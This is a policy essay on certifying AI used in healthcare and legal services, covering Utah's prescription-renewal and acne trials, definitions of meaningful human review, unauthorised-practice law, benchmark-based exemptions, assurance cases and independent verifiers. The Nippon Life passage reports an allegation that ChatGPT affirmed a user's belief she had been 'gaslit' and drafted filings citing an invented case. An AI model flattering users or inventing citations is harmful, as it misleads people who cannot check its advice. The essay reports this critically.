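The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the trial only after the system went live. On 20 April it wrote to the state recommending immediate suspension. The board argued that every prescription renewal requires a new clinical judgement about dose, side effects and new drug interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The consumer group Public Citizen supported the board in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026).

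State officials replied that companies must submit a detailed safety plan, which the state vets. They also set up a joint working group with the board, and the trial continued.

The office's memo of 6 May addresses a related criticism, that the system lacks patients' full medical records. It has access to records of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed, but not to laboratory results, blood-pressure readings, hospital notes or new diagnoses unless the patient mentions them. The system may therefore be unable to distinguish a patient whose kidneys have begun to fail from one whose kidneys are healthy, so a case can be unfamiliar without the data showing it.

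The office answers that renewals without full records are already common. Emergency doctors and online clinics often lack them, and a Utah pharmacist may supply an emergency refill, usually for 30 days, without asking the prescriber. The memo concedes that this defence is incomplete. Emergency doctors can examine the patient, a local pharmacist may know the patient, and past records matter most in long-term illness. The comparison with pharmacists seems particularly weak, since an emergency refill is a stopgap, while Doctronic offers renewals as a regular service.

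Requiring records would exclude many of the people the trial is supposed to help, because an estimated 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The office therefore recommended a compromise in which Doctronic would have to suggest that patients share their records or take a free online appointment, and note why any declined.

The memo also proposes taking flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, off the list. Before each renewal of apixaban, the system would ask about bruising, bleeding, neurological symptoms, planned procedures, and newly started aspirin or similar painkillers. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The first supply would last only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at about day 90 and twice a year after that.

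These questions would miss a newly discovered interaction with a supplement, because they name only drugs that doctors already know are dangerous with apixaban. But the question about bruising could catch bleeding from any cause, including an unknown one, and the short first supply limits how long a mistake can last. Neither safeguard requires the AI to detect that the case is unusual, so they protect this patient better than a higher exam score or a confidence threshold would. They do depend on the patient noticing symptoms, and internal bleeding can be serious before anyone notices it.

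### Acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah allowed a second company, Nolla Health, to use AI to start treatments as well as renew them. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) describes a one-year trial for people with mild to moderate acne. The patient gives a medical history and scans their face with an app that costs $4.99 a month. The AI rates the acne and chooses from eight approved topical drugs.

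Reports conflict on how much physicians review. According to TechSpot, they check the first 100 prescriptions before these go to the pharmacy, then check those of the next 400 patients weekly after they go out, and then check at least 10% of prescriptions each month. But WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that doctors must review every case. The two accounts could both be true of the early months, when physicians see every prescription before or after it goes out, but not of the final phase.

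The choice of drugs may protect patients more than the review does. Nolla's chief executive claims that side effects are limited to local irritation or dryness. If so, even a very poor choice among the eight drugs would do little direct harm, and the state could be fairly confident of this without knowing how the AI handles unusual faces. The remaining danger is that prescribing a cream for spots that aren't acne might delay treatment for the real disease, so officials should want to know how often the system declines to treat a rash that only resembles acne.

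### Utah's draft law

On 24 November 2026, Utah's AI office and a state representative, Dave Shallenberger, published draft legislation for 2027. Nonalgorithmic describes its three classes of clinical AI:

| Class | What the system does | Where Utah would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis; a licensed provider decides before anything happens | In ordinary use |
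| Directive | Carries out a clinical action under an approved written protocol before a provider reviews it | Only under a temporary agreement with the state |
| Integrated autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review | Only under a temporary agreement with the state |

Review is *meaningful* if a licensed provider evaluates the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches them and has the authority to change or reject it. The draft names five practices that don't qualify:

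- looking at some of the outputs but not all of them
- looking at an output only once the patient already has it
- verifying that the software worked or the paperwork was filled in, without judging the output itself
- a default under which the system proceeds if the clinician does nothing
- review by a clinician who is overloaded, rushed or poorly informed about the case.

By this definition, only the first phase of the renewal trial could involve meaningful review. In the second phase, physicians check renewals too late, and in the third they check only a sample. Even the first phase might fall short if the physician sees only what the AI collected and that isn't enough to judge the renewal. The draft would prevent a company from describing the later phases as physician review, but it doesn't forbid the phases themselves, since they run under an agreement with the state.

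The definition is better than simply requiring "a human in the loop", because it covers the conditions in which people stop noticing errors. But it doesn't require the reviewer to know of the latest discoveries.

Under the liability rules, a court would presume that a clinician who acted on a wrong AI output met the standard of care, as long as nothing in the system could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient's lawyer could overturn the presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the error, perhaps by reading the new warning. The presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer.

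If a system acts before a clinician reviews its output, whoever controls it would count as a healthcare provider and could be sued for malpractice. This includes the developer and anyone with the practical ability to configure or disable the system, and the patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. No agreement with the state could waive malpractice liability. Doctronic's terms currently disclaim it and cap damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office's May memo proposes removing the disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals. These rules support an oversight claim because they make it harder for every organisation involved to escape responsibility when something unexpected happens.

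Liability can also push clinicians to follow the AI. Nonalgorithmic describes a Brown University experiment in which 652 adults judged the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. With no AI involved, 56.3% sided with the patient. This rose to 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed, and fell to 48.8% when participants also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. A clinician who expects jurors to judge this way has a reason to defer to the AI even in an unusual case, where its advice may be least reliable. Publishing the AI's error rate could reduce the legal risk of disagreeing with it.

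### Rare and new cases in a trial

The renewal trial should give a good estimate of how often physicians agree with the AI about common drugs and how many referrals they have to handle. It can reveal much less about unfamiliar patients. By the end of the second phase, physicians will have checked renewals for 1,250 patients. If 2% of them, or 25, are unfamiliar, the AI could make no mistakes on those 25 and still plausibly have a failure rate of 11% for unfamiliar patients.

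Random sampling in the final phase finds unfamiliar cases slowly. Suppose the service handles 10,000 renewals a month. Physicians who check 5% of them see about 10 unfamiliar cases a month, so they would need two and a half years to see the 299 required to show a failure rate below 1%. If they checked 10%, they would need 15 months, which is still longer than the 12-month agreement. They could find these cases faster by checking every renewal for patients with uncommon drug combinations and fewer of the routine ones.

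The patients also choose to take part, and the state's memo acknowledges an unknown bias in who uses the service. People who renew online may see doctors less often than other patients do, or be more comfortable with technology, so good results with them might not continue if the service became the normal way to renew a prescription.

Officials could use each real warning about a drug on the list to test how Doctronic responds to new discoveries, which studying more patients can't show. They could record when the warning came out, when Doctronic changed its software, and how many affected patients received a renewal in between. The company already sends the state monthly reports, so adding these three figures would take little work. A year might bring only a handful of warnings. That would be enough to reveal whether the company takes months to respond, but not enough to show that it will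 always respond in time.

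## How legal services by AI are authorised

No American agency reviews legal software before it goes on sale, the way the FDA reviews medical devices. Instead, courts and bar authorities regulate who may practise law, and a lawyer who relies on a tool is responsible for the result. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) therefore cover lawyers' competence with AI tools and their duty to verify AI-assisted work.

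Lawyers also give a kind of certificate whenever they file a document. In federal court, the signer certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe the document's legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. State courts have similar rules. This kind of certificate suits unfamiliar cases because the lawyer signs after seeing the case. But it is reliable only if the lawyer's inquiry was adequate, as the briefs with invented citations showed. Tenants who represent themselves also have to sign, and few of them could tell whether an AI tool had relied on a repealed statute.

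### When software advises the client

When an AI tool advises a tenant directly, no lawyer is responsible for the advice, and the tool's maker may break the law by offering it. American states prohibit the *unauthorised practice of law*, which generally means giving legal advice or acting for other people in legal matters without a licence. An unlicensed person may not represent a friend, though people may represent themselves.

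There is no agreed definition of practising law. An American Bar Association task force tried to write a model definition, but concluded in 2003 that each state should write its own (Bonardi and Branting, 2024, *Certifying Legal AI Assistants for Unrepresented Litigants*). The usual test separates legal information, which anyone may give, from advice about a particular person's case. A tool may tell every visitor how many days Californian tenants have to answer a suit, but its maker is in a weaker legal position if it tells one tenant which defence to raise.

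This test pushes developers to provide general information, so the tenant has to notice that their own case is an exception. It also makes the tools less useful. *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies* (Bednarz, Byram and colleagues, 2026) reports that use of a Los Angeles court's traffic tool more than tripled after the court redesigned it to draw on each user's ticket. A family-law chatbot that had no access to the facts of the user's case was only 60% accurate, which was too unreliable to release.

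In 1999 a federal court in Texas held that the publisher of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people fill in wills and other forms, was practising law without a licence. Within months, Texas legislators exempted such software, regardless of how well it worked, provided it carried a clear notice that it was no substitute for a lawyer's advice.

DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, alleged that the company had never tested whether its AI performed as well as a human lawyer, and had employed no lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. DoNotPay settled without admitting the allegations. It agreed to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers, and stop claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

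This case is probably the closest American law comes to policing performance claims about legal AI. But the FTC acted only after the product was on sale, and other companies can avoid a similar case by making weaker claims about their products.

OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT have prohibited its use for tailored legal advice since 29 October 2025, according to a complaint that the insurer Nippon Life (2026) filed against the company in a federal court in Chicago. The suit concerns Graciela Dela Torre, who settled a disability claim against the insurer in January 2024 and gave up any right to sue over it again. A year later, her lawyer told her that she couldn't reopen the case. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) summarises the allegation that she then uploaded the correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit", and it replied that she had.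 She then allegedly dismissed her lawyers and made more than 60 court filings that ChatGPT had written, one of which cited an invented case.

Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of unlicensed practice, of interfering with the settlement and of abusing the court process. In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026). The case was still pending when Kalish's article appeared on 9 October, and there was no news of a ruling by early December.

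Illinois has a nineteenth-century statute against unlicensed persons practising law and a 1917 statute against corporations doing so. Kalish considers the 1917 statute the obvious fit, but Nippon Life relied on the older one. OpenAI could win this part of the case because of that choice, and the ruling may then leave the main question open.

Nippon Life's claim of unlicensed practice doesn't depend on whether the advice was wrong. The insurer mentions that ChatGPT passed the bar exam, but stresses that no state has admitted it to practise. The legal question was also familiar, since courts regularly deal with settlements like Dela Torre's. A win for the insurer would therefore establish that a company needs permission to give legal advice through software, but not how good the software must be for the company to get that permission.

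### Exemption by benchmark

Bonardi and Branting, writing in a Columbia University law review, would tie permission to accuracy. They reason that the prohibition exists to protect people from bad advice, so it shouldn't cover a source that demonstrably gives good advice. Their scheme would exempt a certified tool in roughly these steps:

1. A certifying body lists the tasks that people without lawyers need help with, such as finding a legal remedy or drafting a court paper.
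2. For each task, the body chooses a public benchmark, a way of scoring it and a pass mark.
3. The developer shows that its tool reaches the pass mark on every task it will offer.
4. The tool includes a classifier that works out which task each question involves. If the tool has no certificate for that task, it must tell the user so instead of answering.
5. After release, the developer compares users' questions with the benchmark and reports any large difference. The certifying body monitors the tool and responds to complaints.

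The pass mark comes from weighing benefits against harms. Let A be the average benefit of correct advice, B the average harm of incorrect advice, and α the tool's accuracy. The tool does more good than harm if

α × A > (1 − α) × B, so α > B / (A + B)

If the harm equals the benefit, the tool must be more than 50% accurate. The pass mark rises to 67% if the harm is twice the benefit, and to 95% if it is nineteen times the benefit, as it might be for a tenant who loses a home. The strictest version of the scheme requires the regulator to measure A and B. A looser version accepts estimates, and the loosest only requires the developer to disclose the tool's accuracy.

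Certifying one task at a time is sensible, because a tool may fill in forms well but interview people badly. The scoring method matters as much as the pass mark, though. At a pass mark of 67%, Claude Opus 4.8 would have passed *Legal Research Bench* if partial credit counted and failed if it did not. For drafting, Bonardi and Branting suggest Bleu, which measures how closely a text's wording matches a model answer, and give 85 out of 100 as a possible pass mark. A 100-word draft that differs from the model answer by one word scores about 97, even if that word gives a tenant the wrong number of days to reply.

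They also match each task with existing benchmarks to show that the scheme is feasible:

| Task | Benchmark | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Give general legal information | JEC-QA | Questions from China's bar exam |
| Find out the user's aims and facts | LawBench Consultation | Requests for help under Chinese law |
| Identify a possible remedy | Learned Hands | Americans' descriptions of their problems, sorted by legal topic |
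| Judge whether the facts support a claim | SARA | Questions on American tax statutes |
| Predict the outcome | More than 30 datasets | Decisions of various courts |
| Draft a court paper | BUILDNyAI | Indian judgments with their parts labelled |

Learned Hands is the only benchmark that comes close to covering a Californian tenant's problem, and it tests only whether a tool can recognise a housing problem, not solve one. Bonardi and Branting acknowledge that many of the benchmarks are specific to particular jurisdictions, but they expect researchers to write more once regulators offer the exemption.

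Even a good Californian benchmark would contain few unfamiliar cases, so a tool could get every one of them wrong and still reach a 95% pass mark. The classifier wouldn't flag these questions either, because it sorts them by task. It would classify Tenant C's question about whether a posted notice came too late as an ordinary question about a defence, although no court has decided the point.

This scheme has even more trouble with changes in the law. Suppose a tool answers 90% of questions correctly and the pass mark is 67%. An amendment then changes the right answer to 30% of the questions, and the tool keeps giving the old answers. Its true accuracy falls to about 63%, so by Bonardi and Branting's formula it now does more harm than good. But if nobody updates the benchmark, the tool still scores 90%, and a competitor that follows the new law loses marks on the changed questions.

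The developer wouldn't detect this by comparing users' questions with the benchmark, because tenants would keep asking the same questions. Bonardi and Branting leave the best way of handling such changes to future work. At a minimum, the certifying body would have to rewrite the affected questions before each amendment took effect and retest every tool.

Publishing the questions lets anyone repeat the test, but it lets models learn the answers in training. *Machine unlearning* removes chosen material from a trained model, but a developer can only remove what it can find, and standard filters miss most reworded test questions. Bonardi and Branting expected this method to solve the problem soon, which now looks optimistic. A certifying body could keep its current questions secret, as bar examiners do, and publish each set after its last use.

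### Authorising the organisation

England and Wales already let authorised firms use AI to do legal work for the public. Their licensing rules cover less work than America's. As Bonardi and Branting note, giving legal advice doesn't count as practising law in the United Kingdom, so a chatbot that only advised tenants wouldn't need a licence. Firms do need one for certain *reserved activities*, such as conducting litigation.

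In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) approved Garfield.Law, which the SRA describes as the first purely AI-based firm it has authorised. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm In Bid To Broaden Access* lists its prices, from £2 for a polite reminder to £50 for the court claim.

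The Law Gazette reports that authorisation took eight months and came with conditions. The system must not propose case law, because language models are prone to inventing it, and it needs the client's approval for every step.

The ban on case law prevents a common failure but may cause a rarer one. If a court decided last week that a certain kind of late fee is unlawful, Garfield couldn't tell its client about that decision. The approval rule keeps the client in control, but most clients are business owners who probably wouldn't know of the decision either.

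Named solicitors are still accountable for Garfield's work, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. The SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* lists the firm's co-founder Philip Young as head of both legal practice and finance. The SRA also licenses the firm for probate work and for speaking in court, neither of which is part of its debt-recovery service. So an organisation's licence can cover much more than the work its software has been doing. When it was approved, Garfield was already considering housing disrepair claims, which raise quite different legal questions from an unpaid invoice.

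In June 2026 a freelance consultant who used Garfield won a trial over £7,000 in unpaid fees. *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial* (Bar & Bench) reports that Garfield prepared the witness statements, the disclosure of evidence and the bundle of papers for the trial. *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first* (Robbie, 2026) adds that no lawyer oversaw this work. The win shows that Garfield can prepare an entire small claim, but a single familiar dispute provides almost no evidence of its error rate.

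Other firms are following. Lawfairy has obtained a British visa for a Swiss client, its first completed case for a consumer, according to Rose's *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (2026). Britain changes its immigration rules several times a year, so Lawfairy's record after each change would help show how well it handles unfamiliar cases. Conclusive Legal, which sells fixed-price litigation and calls itself "human first", opened on 24 November after the SRA approved it, according to Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026).

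The nearest American equivalents are in Utah and Arizona. Utah's Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox for legal services in 2020, separate from the state's later trials of medical AI. Companies in the sandbox may offer services that would otherwise count as unauthorised practice of law, and Bonardi and Branting note that the provider can be software. The court's rules put software that works without a lawyer in the highest risk category, which means closer monitoring.

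Since 2021, Arizona has licensed *alternative business structures*, which are law firms that people other than lawyers may own. Each must have a lawyer responsible for compliance. A technology company can therefore own a law firm in Arizona, but the licence doesn't allow its software to practise law, so the firm's lawyers are still responsible for the software's advice.

Utah's reports from the sandbox's first years record roughly one complaint of harm for every several thousand services. That is encouraging for the reform as a whole, but people provided most of those services, so the figure is weak evidence about AI.

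Complaints also leave out clients who never discover a mistake. If one service in 5,000 leads to a complaint, but only one harmed client in 100 complains, then one service in 50 causes harm. Client complaints wouldn't cover harm to opponents either, such as the legal fees Nippon Life wants OpenAI to repay. Independent lawyers could get a better estimate by checking a random sample of cases, including those without complaints.

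### Promising not to prosecute

Rewriting the rules on legal practice can take years. A toolkit by Bednarz and colleagues at the Institute for the Advancement of the American Legal System and Duke University describes a quicker option, the *non-prosecution policy*, in which a regulator announces that it will ordinarily not take action for unauthorised practice against certain kinds of tool that meet stated conditions. Colorado adopted the first general policy of this kind in September 2025. A regulator can also write a *no-action letter*, which covers a single product based on the facts its maker has submitted.

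Bednarz and colleagues accept that the prohibition protects the public, but argue that it also shields lawyers from competition and deters developers who can't tell what it allows. Enforcement is rare, and many cases begin when a lawyer reports a competitor, not when a client reports harm. The toolkit suggests that a policy could favour tools built for legal work over general chatbots. These legal tools often have a narrow purpose, some oversight by lawyers and a way to refer users to a person.

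Those design features are worth having, but a way to reach a lawyer helps Tenant C only if the tool detects that the law is unsettled. A regulator would have to test separately whether it does.

The promise doesn't change the law or bind other authorities, and the regulator can withdraw it. A company also can't use it as a defence in a civil suit, so an insurer in Nippon Life's position could still sue in a state that had such a policy. Bednarz and colleagues call these policies "a bridge, not a destination" and acknowledge that there is little evidence yet on how consumers fare under them. Like Utah's agreement with Doctronic, a non-prosecution policy gives a company limited permission without anyone certifying its product.

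### Courts under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates some legal AI as a product, mainly when judges use it. Its high-risk list includes systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. The list also includes systems used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. Makers of all these systems will have the same kinds of duties on accuracy and testing as makers of medical AI.

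The category excludes purely administrative software, such as a program that removes names from judgments. It also excludes systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task without materially influencing the decision.

The category also leaves out most software that advises the parties. A system that summarises tenancy law for the judge would be high-risk, but the same model generally wouldn't be if it drafted the tenant's defence. The Act's focus on judicial authorities makes it doubtful that tools for people without lawyers would count as high-risk, though Bonardi and Branting thought some might. A tenant's chatbot would still have to disclose that it is an AI.

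This makes some sense because a judge's mistake binds both sides, while a judge can often correct a party's mistake. But the judge cannot do so if the tenant relies on an outdated deadline and the judge never sees the defence.

### An imperfect tool or no lawyer

The argument for allowing these tools is that many people cannot get a lawyer. Bednarz and colleagues report that more than 75% of civil cases in American state courts involve at least one party without a lawyer. Over 100 million Americans earn too much for legal aid and too little to pay for a lawyer. American lawyers would each have to increase their free work from about 30 hours a year to more than 900 to give every household with a legal need even some help.

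For many tenants, the realistic alternative to an AI tool is no help. A tenant who would otherwise file nothing is likely to lose by default, so even a mediocre answer usually improves their position. Banning specialised tools may also leave people with only general chatbots, which they already use. Kalish cites two studies in which detection software flagged AI writing in more than 18% of court filings by people without lawyers.

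These people are also the least able to notice a tool's errors. A lawyer who doubts a deadline the tool gives can look it up, but a tenant may have no reason to doubt it, especially if the law has just changed. Bednarz and colleagues also warn of a two-tier system, in which richer people get well-designed tools and poorer people get inferior or unvetted ones.

How much a tool helps depends on what its users would have done without it. Suppose it gives 90 out of 100 tenants a sound answer. If all 100 would otherwise have filed nothing, it helps those 90 and leaves most of the other 10 about where they were. If all 100 would otherwise have seen a legal aid lawyer who would have given 98 of them a sound answer, eight fewer tenants get one with the tool.

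Official approval could increase this harm by persuading people who have a lawyer that they don't need one. According to Nippon Life, Dela Torre's lawyers had given her the right answer before she turned to ChatGPT. A regulator could find out how common this is by having each tool ask new users whether they have a lawyer or could get one, and comparing how the two groups' cases turn out.

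## What a certificate for unfamiliar situations could contain

Records of how tenants' cases turn out would be useful evidence, but only about one part of an AI service. A certifier may also have test results, a code review, complaint logs and the company's promises about updates. Someone has to work out what all this evidence supports together and where it leaves gaps.

### Joining the evidence into one argument

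Engineers use *assurance cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) describes their parts as a main claim divided into smaller claims, the evidence, and the arguments that connect the evidence to the claims. The FDA encourages medical device makers to use assurance cases.

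Suppose the main claim is that the prescription system will stop a renewal once a published warning shows it to be dangerous. Staff must notice the warning and add the interaction to the list of blocked combinations. The system must then find out that the patient takes the supplement, and the code must block the match. If the two staff steps each succeed 99% of the time, the question about supplements works 90% of the time, the code always works, and the failures are independent, the whole chain works in 88% of cases (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90). Writing out the argument shows that the company should improve its questions about supplements, which a certifier who saw only the flawless code might miss.

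At the University of York, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, adapted the idea to learned models. For software that screens X-rays for cancer, their six stages would run roughly like this:

1. The team decides which dangers the model must control. This depends on the clinic, including whether a clinician checks each result.
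2. It turns them into measurable requirements, such as the highest acceptable rates of missed cancers and false alarms.
3. It collects and checks data on the kinds of patients and X-ray machines the software will meet.
4. It trains the model, tests it and records its choices.
5. Someone independent of the model's development verifies it on data that played no part in training.
6. The team installs the model, tests it in realistic conditions and monitors it in use.

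Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument. The full process yields 34 items of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is safe*, which applies it to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians.

The sixth stage matters most for unfamiliar cases. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to write down the key assumptions behind their tests, check them while the system runs, and plan what to do if one fails. In their example, a car whose pedestrian detector works only in daylight measures the light and hands control to the driver when it gets too dark. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) notes that the emergency brake's developers likewise paired their written case with a detector of unusual inputs. For the prescription system, one assumption could be that nobody has issued a new warning about the drug since the tests. Software would check this before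 each renewal and, if it no longer held, protect patients like the one on apixaban by sending them to a physician.

AMLAS covers only the learned component and takes the safety requirements for the whole system as given. It focuses mainly on models that learn from labelled examples, so a certifier would have to adapt it for a language model that can write almost anything. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* adds that assurance cases of this kind don't fully address how clinicians and AI affect each other.

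### A sepsis adviser

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied parts of AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a research system for patients with sepsis. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers worked with clinical experts to define four dangerous decisions, such as giving almost no treatment to a patient with very low blood pressure, and then looked for these decisions in 984,269 data points from intensive care records.

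In 21,489 cases (2.2%), doctors had made one of the four decisions that the AI Clinician's developers defined as dangerous. The original AI Clinician recommended such a decision in 20,079 cases. The researchers retrained it with a penalty for these decisions, which lowered the figure to 18,929, about 12% below the doctors'. A fixed rule could catch all the remaining dangerous recommendations and pass them to a clinician. Blocking them outright would be a mistake, because a few patients need unusual treatment. After some brain haemorrhages, for instance, doctors raise blood pressure on purpose.

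Festor and colleagues did not test the system on a ward, and they list other dangers that still need rules, such as giving extra fluid to patients with heart failure. Their evidence supports a claim only about four named hazards in old records, and a reader could easily mistake that for a claim that the system is safe.

### Arguing for a decision already made

In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case had been completed recently, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that it missed the key dangers. Its writers had assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service was safe anyway, and had treated the work as paperwork. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that safety cases encourage this kind of failure, because people whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend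 to look for evidence that it is.

A company that has already signed contracts with clinics is under the same pressure. Language models make the problem worse because they can write a fluent assurance case in minutes, so good writing is no longer much evidence that anyone thought hard about the risks.

A certifier can reduce the danger by setting the pass marks before anyone sees the results, and by paying a second team to argue that the system is unsafe. Engineers call the objections this team looks for *defeaters*. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) mentions attempts to generate defeaters with language models, which is a better use of the models than having them argue that the system is safe. The second team needs access to the system itself, because the written case may leave out the flaw.

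### Tests and controls before and after approval

A certifier should keep its test questions secret until it retires them, and base some of the questions in each new set on the latest drug warnings and amended statutes. In stress tests, it might misspell a supplement's name, enter two conflicting doses, or have a tenant change their story halfway through. Both methods cover only problems that someone has anticipated.

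Widening the system's autonomy in stages adds real cases to those written for testing. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a retinal diagnosis system that spends six months advising a hospital's clinicians, who can still overrule it. Moving to the next stage should depend on how many unfamiliar cases the system has handled, not on a date or a total number of patients. Showing that it fails on no more than 5% of unfamiliar cases, which is a lenient limit, takes 59 such patients without a failure. If 2% of patients are unfamiliar cases, that means about 2,950 patients in all, whereas Utah's renewal trial moves to sampled review after 1,250.

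Once a system works alone, the certifier depends partly on reports of harm. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, point out that US airlines must report incidents, but that the country has no standard, compulsory channel for reporting AI failures. Reports can reveal dangers that reviewers don't know about. If several patients on apixaban bleed, a shared record of what else they take might reveal the interaction with the supplement before any journal publishes it.

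A certificate should expire when the model changes, because two versions with equal test scores can treat unfamiliar cases differently. The developer can give the certifier a digital fingerprint of the approved software, which is a short code that changes if any part of the software does. The certifier can then compare it with the fingerprint of the version in use. An addition to the interaction list might need only a short, fixed set of tests. The certifier also needs the power to suspend or revoke the certificate quickly, and clinics need someone to take over the patients when that happens.

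### How many cases to review

The formula for a clean record also applies to reviews after approval. If the error rate is p, the chance of finding at least one error in n cases is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, a review of 100 cases has a 63% chance of finding an error. If a fault affects only 0.2% of cases, the same review has an 82% chance of missing it.

| Cases reviewed | Chance of finding a 1% fault | Chance of finding a 0.2% fault |
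|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 18% |
| 300 | 95% | 45% |
| 500 | 99% | 63% |
| 1,500 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The chance of finding a fault depends on the number of cases reviewed, not the percentage. A 5% sample is 500 cases for a service with 10,000 renewals a month, but only 50 for one with 1,000, and 50 cases have only about a 10% chance of revealing the rarer fault. A rule that every service must review 5% of its cases therefore protects patients of small services much less. Reviewers must also recognise the error. If they notice it only half the time, they need about 3,000 cases instead of 1,500 for the same 95% chance of catching it.

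Focusing the review on unusual cases helps far more than enlarging it. Suppose 2% of cases are unusual and contain all the errors. A fault that occurs in 0.2% of all cases then occurs in 10% of the unusual ones, so reviewing 29 unusual cases gives a 95% chance of finding it.

For example, one of the AI Clinician's four dangerous decisions can arise only when a patient's blood pressure and central venous pressure are both low, which was true of 661 of the 984,269 data points (0.07%). Someone who read 1,000 data points at random would have about an even chance of missing all 661, but a simple search of the records finds them all.

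Such a search works only if somebody knows what to look for. The patient on apixaban takes a common drug with a common supplement, so a search for rare combinations would miss them, but a search for drugs with a recent warning would find them. Reviewers should therefore also check some cases at random, to find faults that nobody has imagined. With 500 reviews a month, they might check 300 unusual cases and 200 chosen at random from the rest. If a fault affects 0.2% of the rest, the 200 random checks have a 33% chance of finding it in one month and a 91% chance over six.

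They would also have to weight the two groups by how common each is when reporting an error rate. If 30 of the 300 unusual cases and 1 of the 200 others contain errors, the raw rate is 6.2%. But only 2% of all cases are unusual, so the best estimate of the overall rate is about 0.7% (0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.5%).

If reviewers check one renewal in 20 at random, an average of 19 bad renewals will go unreviewed before they check a bad one. When they find an error, the certificate should oblige the company to search its records for the patients they missed and contact them.

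### Who should certify

A public agency can demand records and suspend a system, and it doesn't depend on the developer for business. New York has chosen this option for AI models in general. Shanklin (2026), in *New York Will Independently Test AI Models*, reports that the state's research centre will check companies' work instead of relying on their claims. But an agency may struggle to hire enough people who understand both the software and the medicine or law.

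Professional boards know what good care and good advice look like, but their members could lose work to the systems they would be judging. Boards seem better suited to writing questions and marking answers than to deciding alone which systems may enter the market.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue for independent certifiers. Buyers can't tell a careful company from one that imitates its language, so a company gains little by being careful. Being careful can even hurt it, because competitors and opposing lawyers can use the system weaknesses it publishes. An independent certificate would let buyers see a careful company's effort. Papakonstantinou and colleagues also want certifiers to examine the whole service in use, since results depend on the users, staff and safeguards around the model, and to ask for evidence that the service benefits people. None of the ten existing schemes they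 reviewed requires such evidence.

They answer the objection that this is a job for legislation by saying that certifiers can work while legislators catch up. Large buyers can also make a voluntary scheme almost compulsory, as they did with SOC 2, an audit of how companies protect customers' data. This is a convincing argument for outside checks. But they also want a signal that the market can read easily, which is harder to combine with a truthful certificate, because patients who see a badge may well assume that the system can handle anything.

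Connecticut will test private verification in a pilot from October 2027 to March 2031. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five *independent verification organisations*. Fathom, which promotes the idea, describes the scheme as voluntary. Each applicant proposes the harms it will check for, the level of risk it considers acceptable and how it will measure that risk. A verifier could specialise in drug interactions, for example, but companies could choose whichever verifier has the easiest standard. Papakonstantinou and colleagues recommend regular checks on whether certifiers agree with each other, which would help expose this.

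The act requires verifiers to have procedures for reassessing a model when the company makes a material change to it, including to its training data, its intended use or the setting it works in. A new drug warning or an amended statute can create unfamiliar cases, but the company doesn't make those changes, so the act doesn't clearly require reassessment after them. A verifier could still add this to its own procedures.

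The state can withdraw a verifier's approval if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the verifier was supposed to check for, and the harm exposes a serious flaw in the verifier's methods. That gives verifiers a reason to be strict. But officials must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts, and few of the rare failures may have come to light by then.

According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), California's governor signed laws in September 2026 on independent verifiers and on a registry of AI auditors, and Illinois requires yearly outside audits of the major frontier developers. These laws are not specific to medicine or legal services, so an audit under them might never test a system on eviction deadlines.

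### Who pays the verifier

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that outside assessment can reduce conflicts of interest. However, a verifier still has a reason to please a company that chooses and pays it. Connecticut requires applicants to have a policy on such conflicts but does not ban them from charging the companies they verify.

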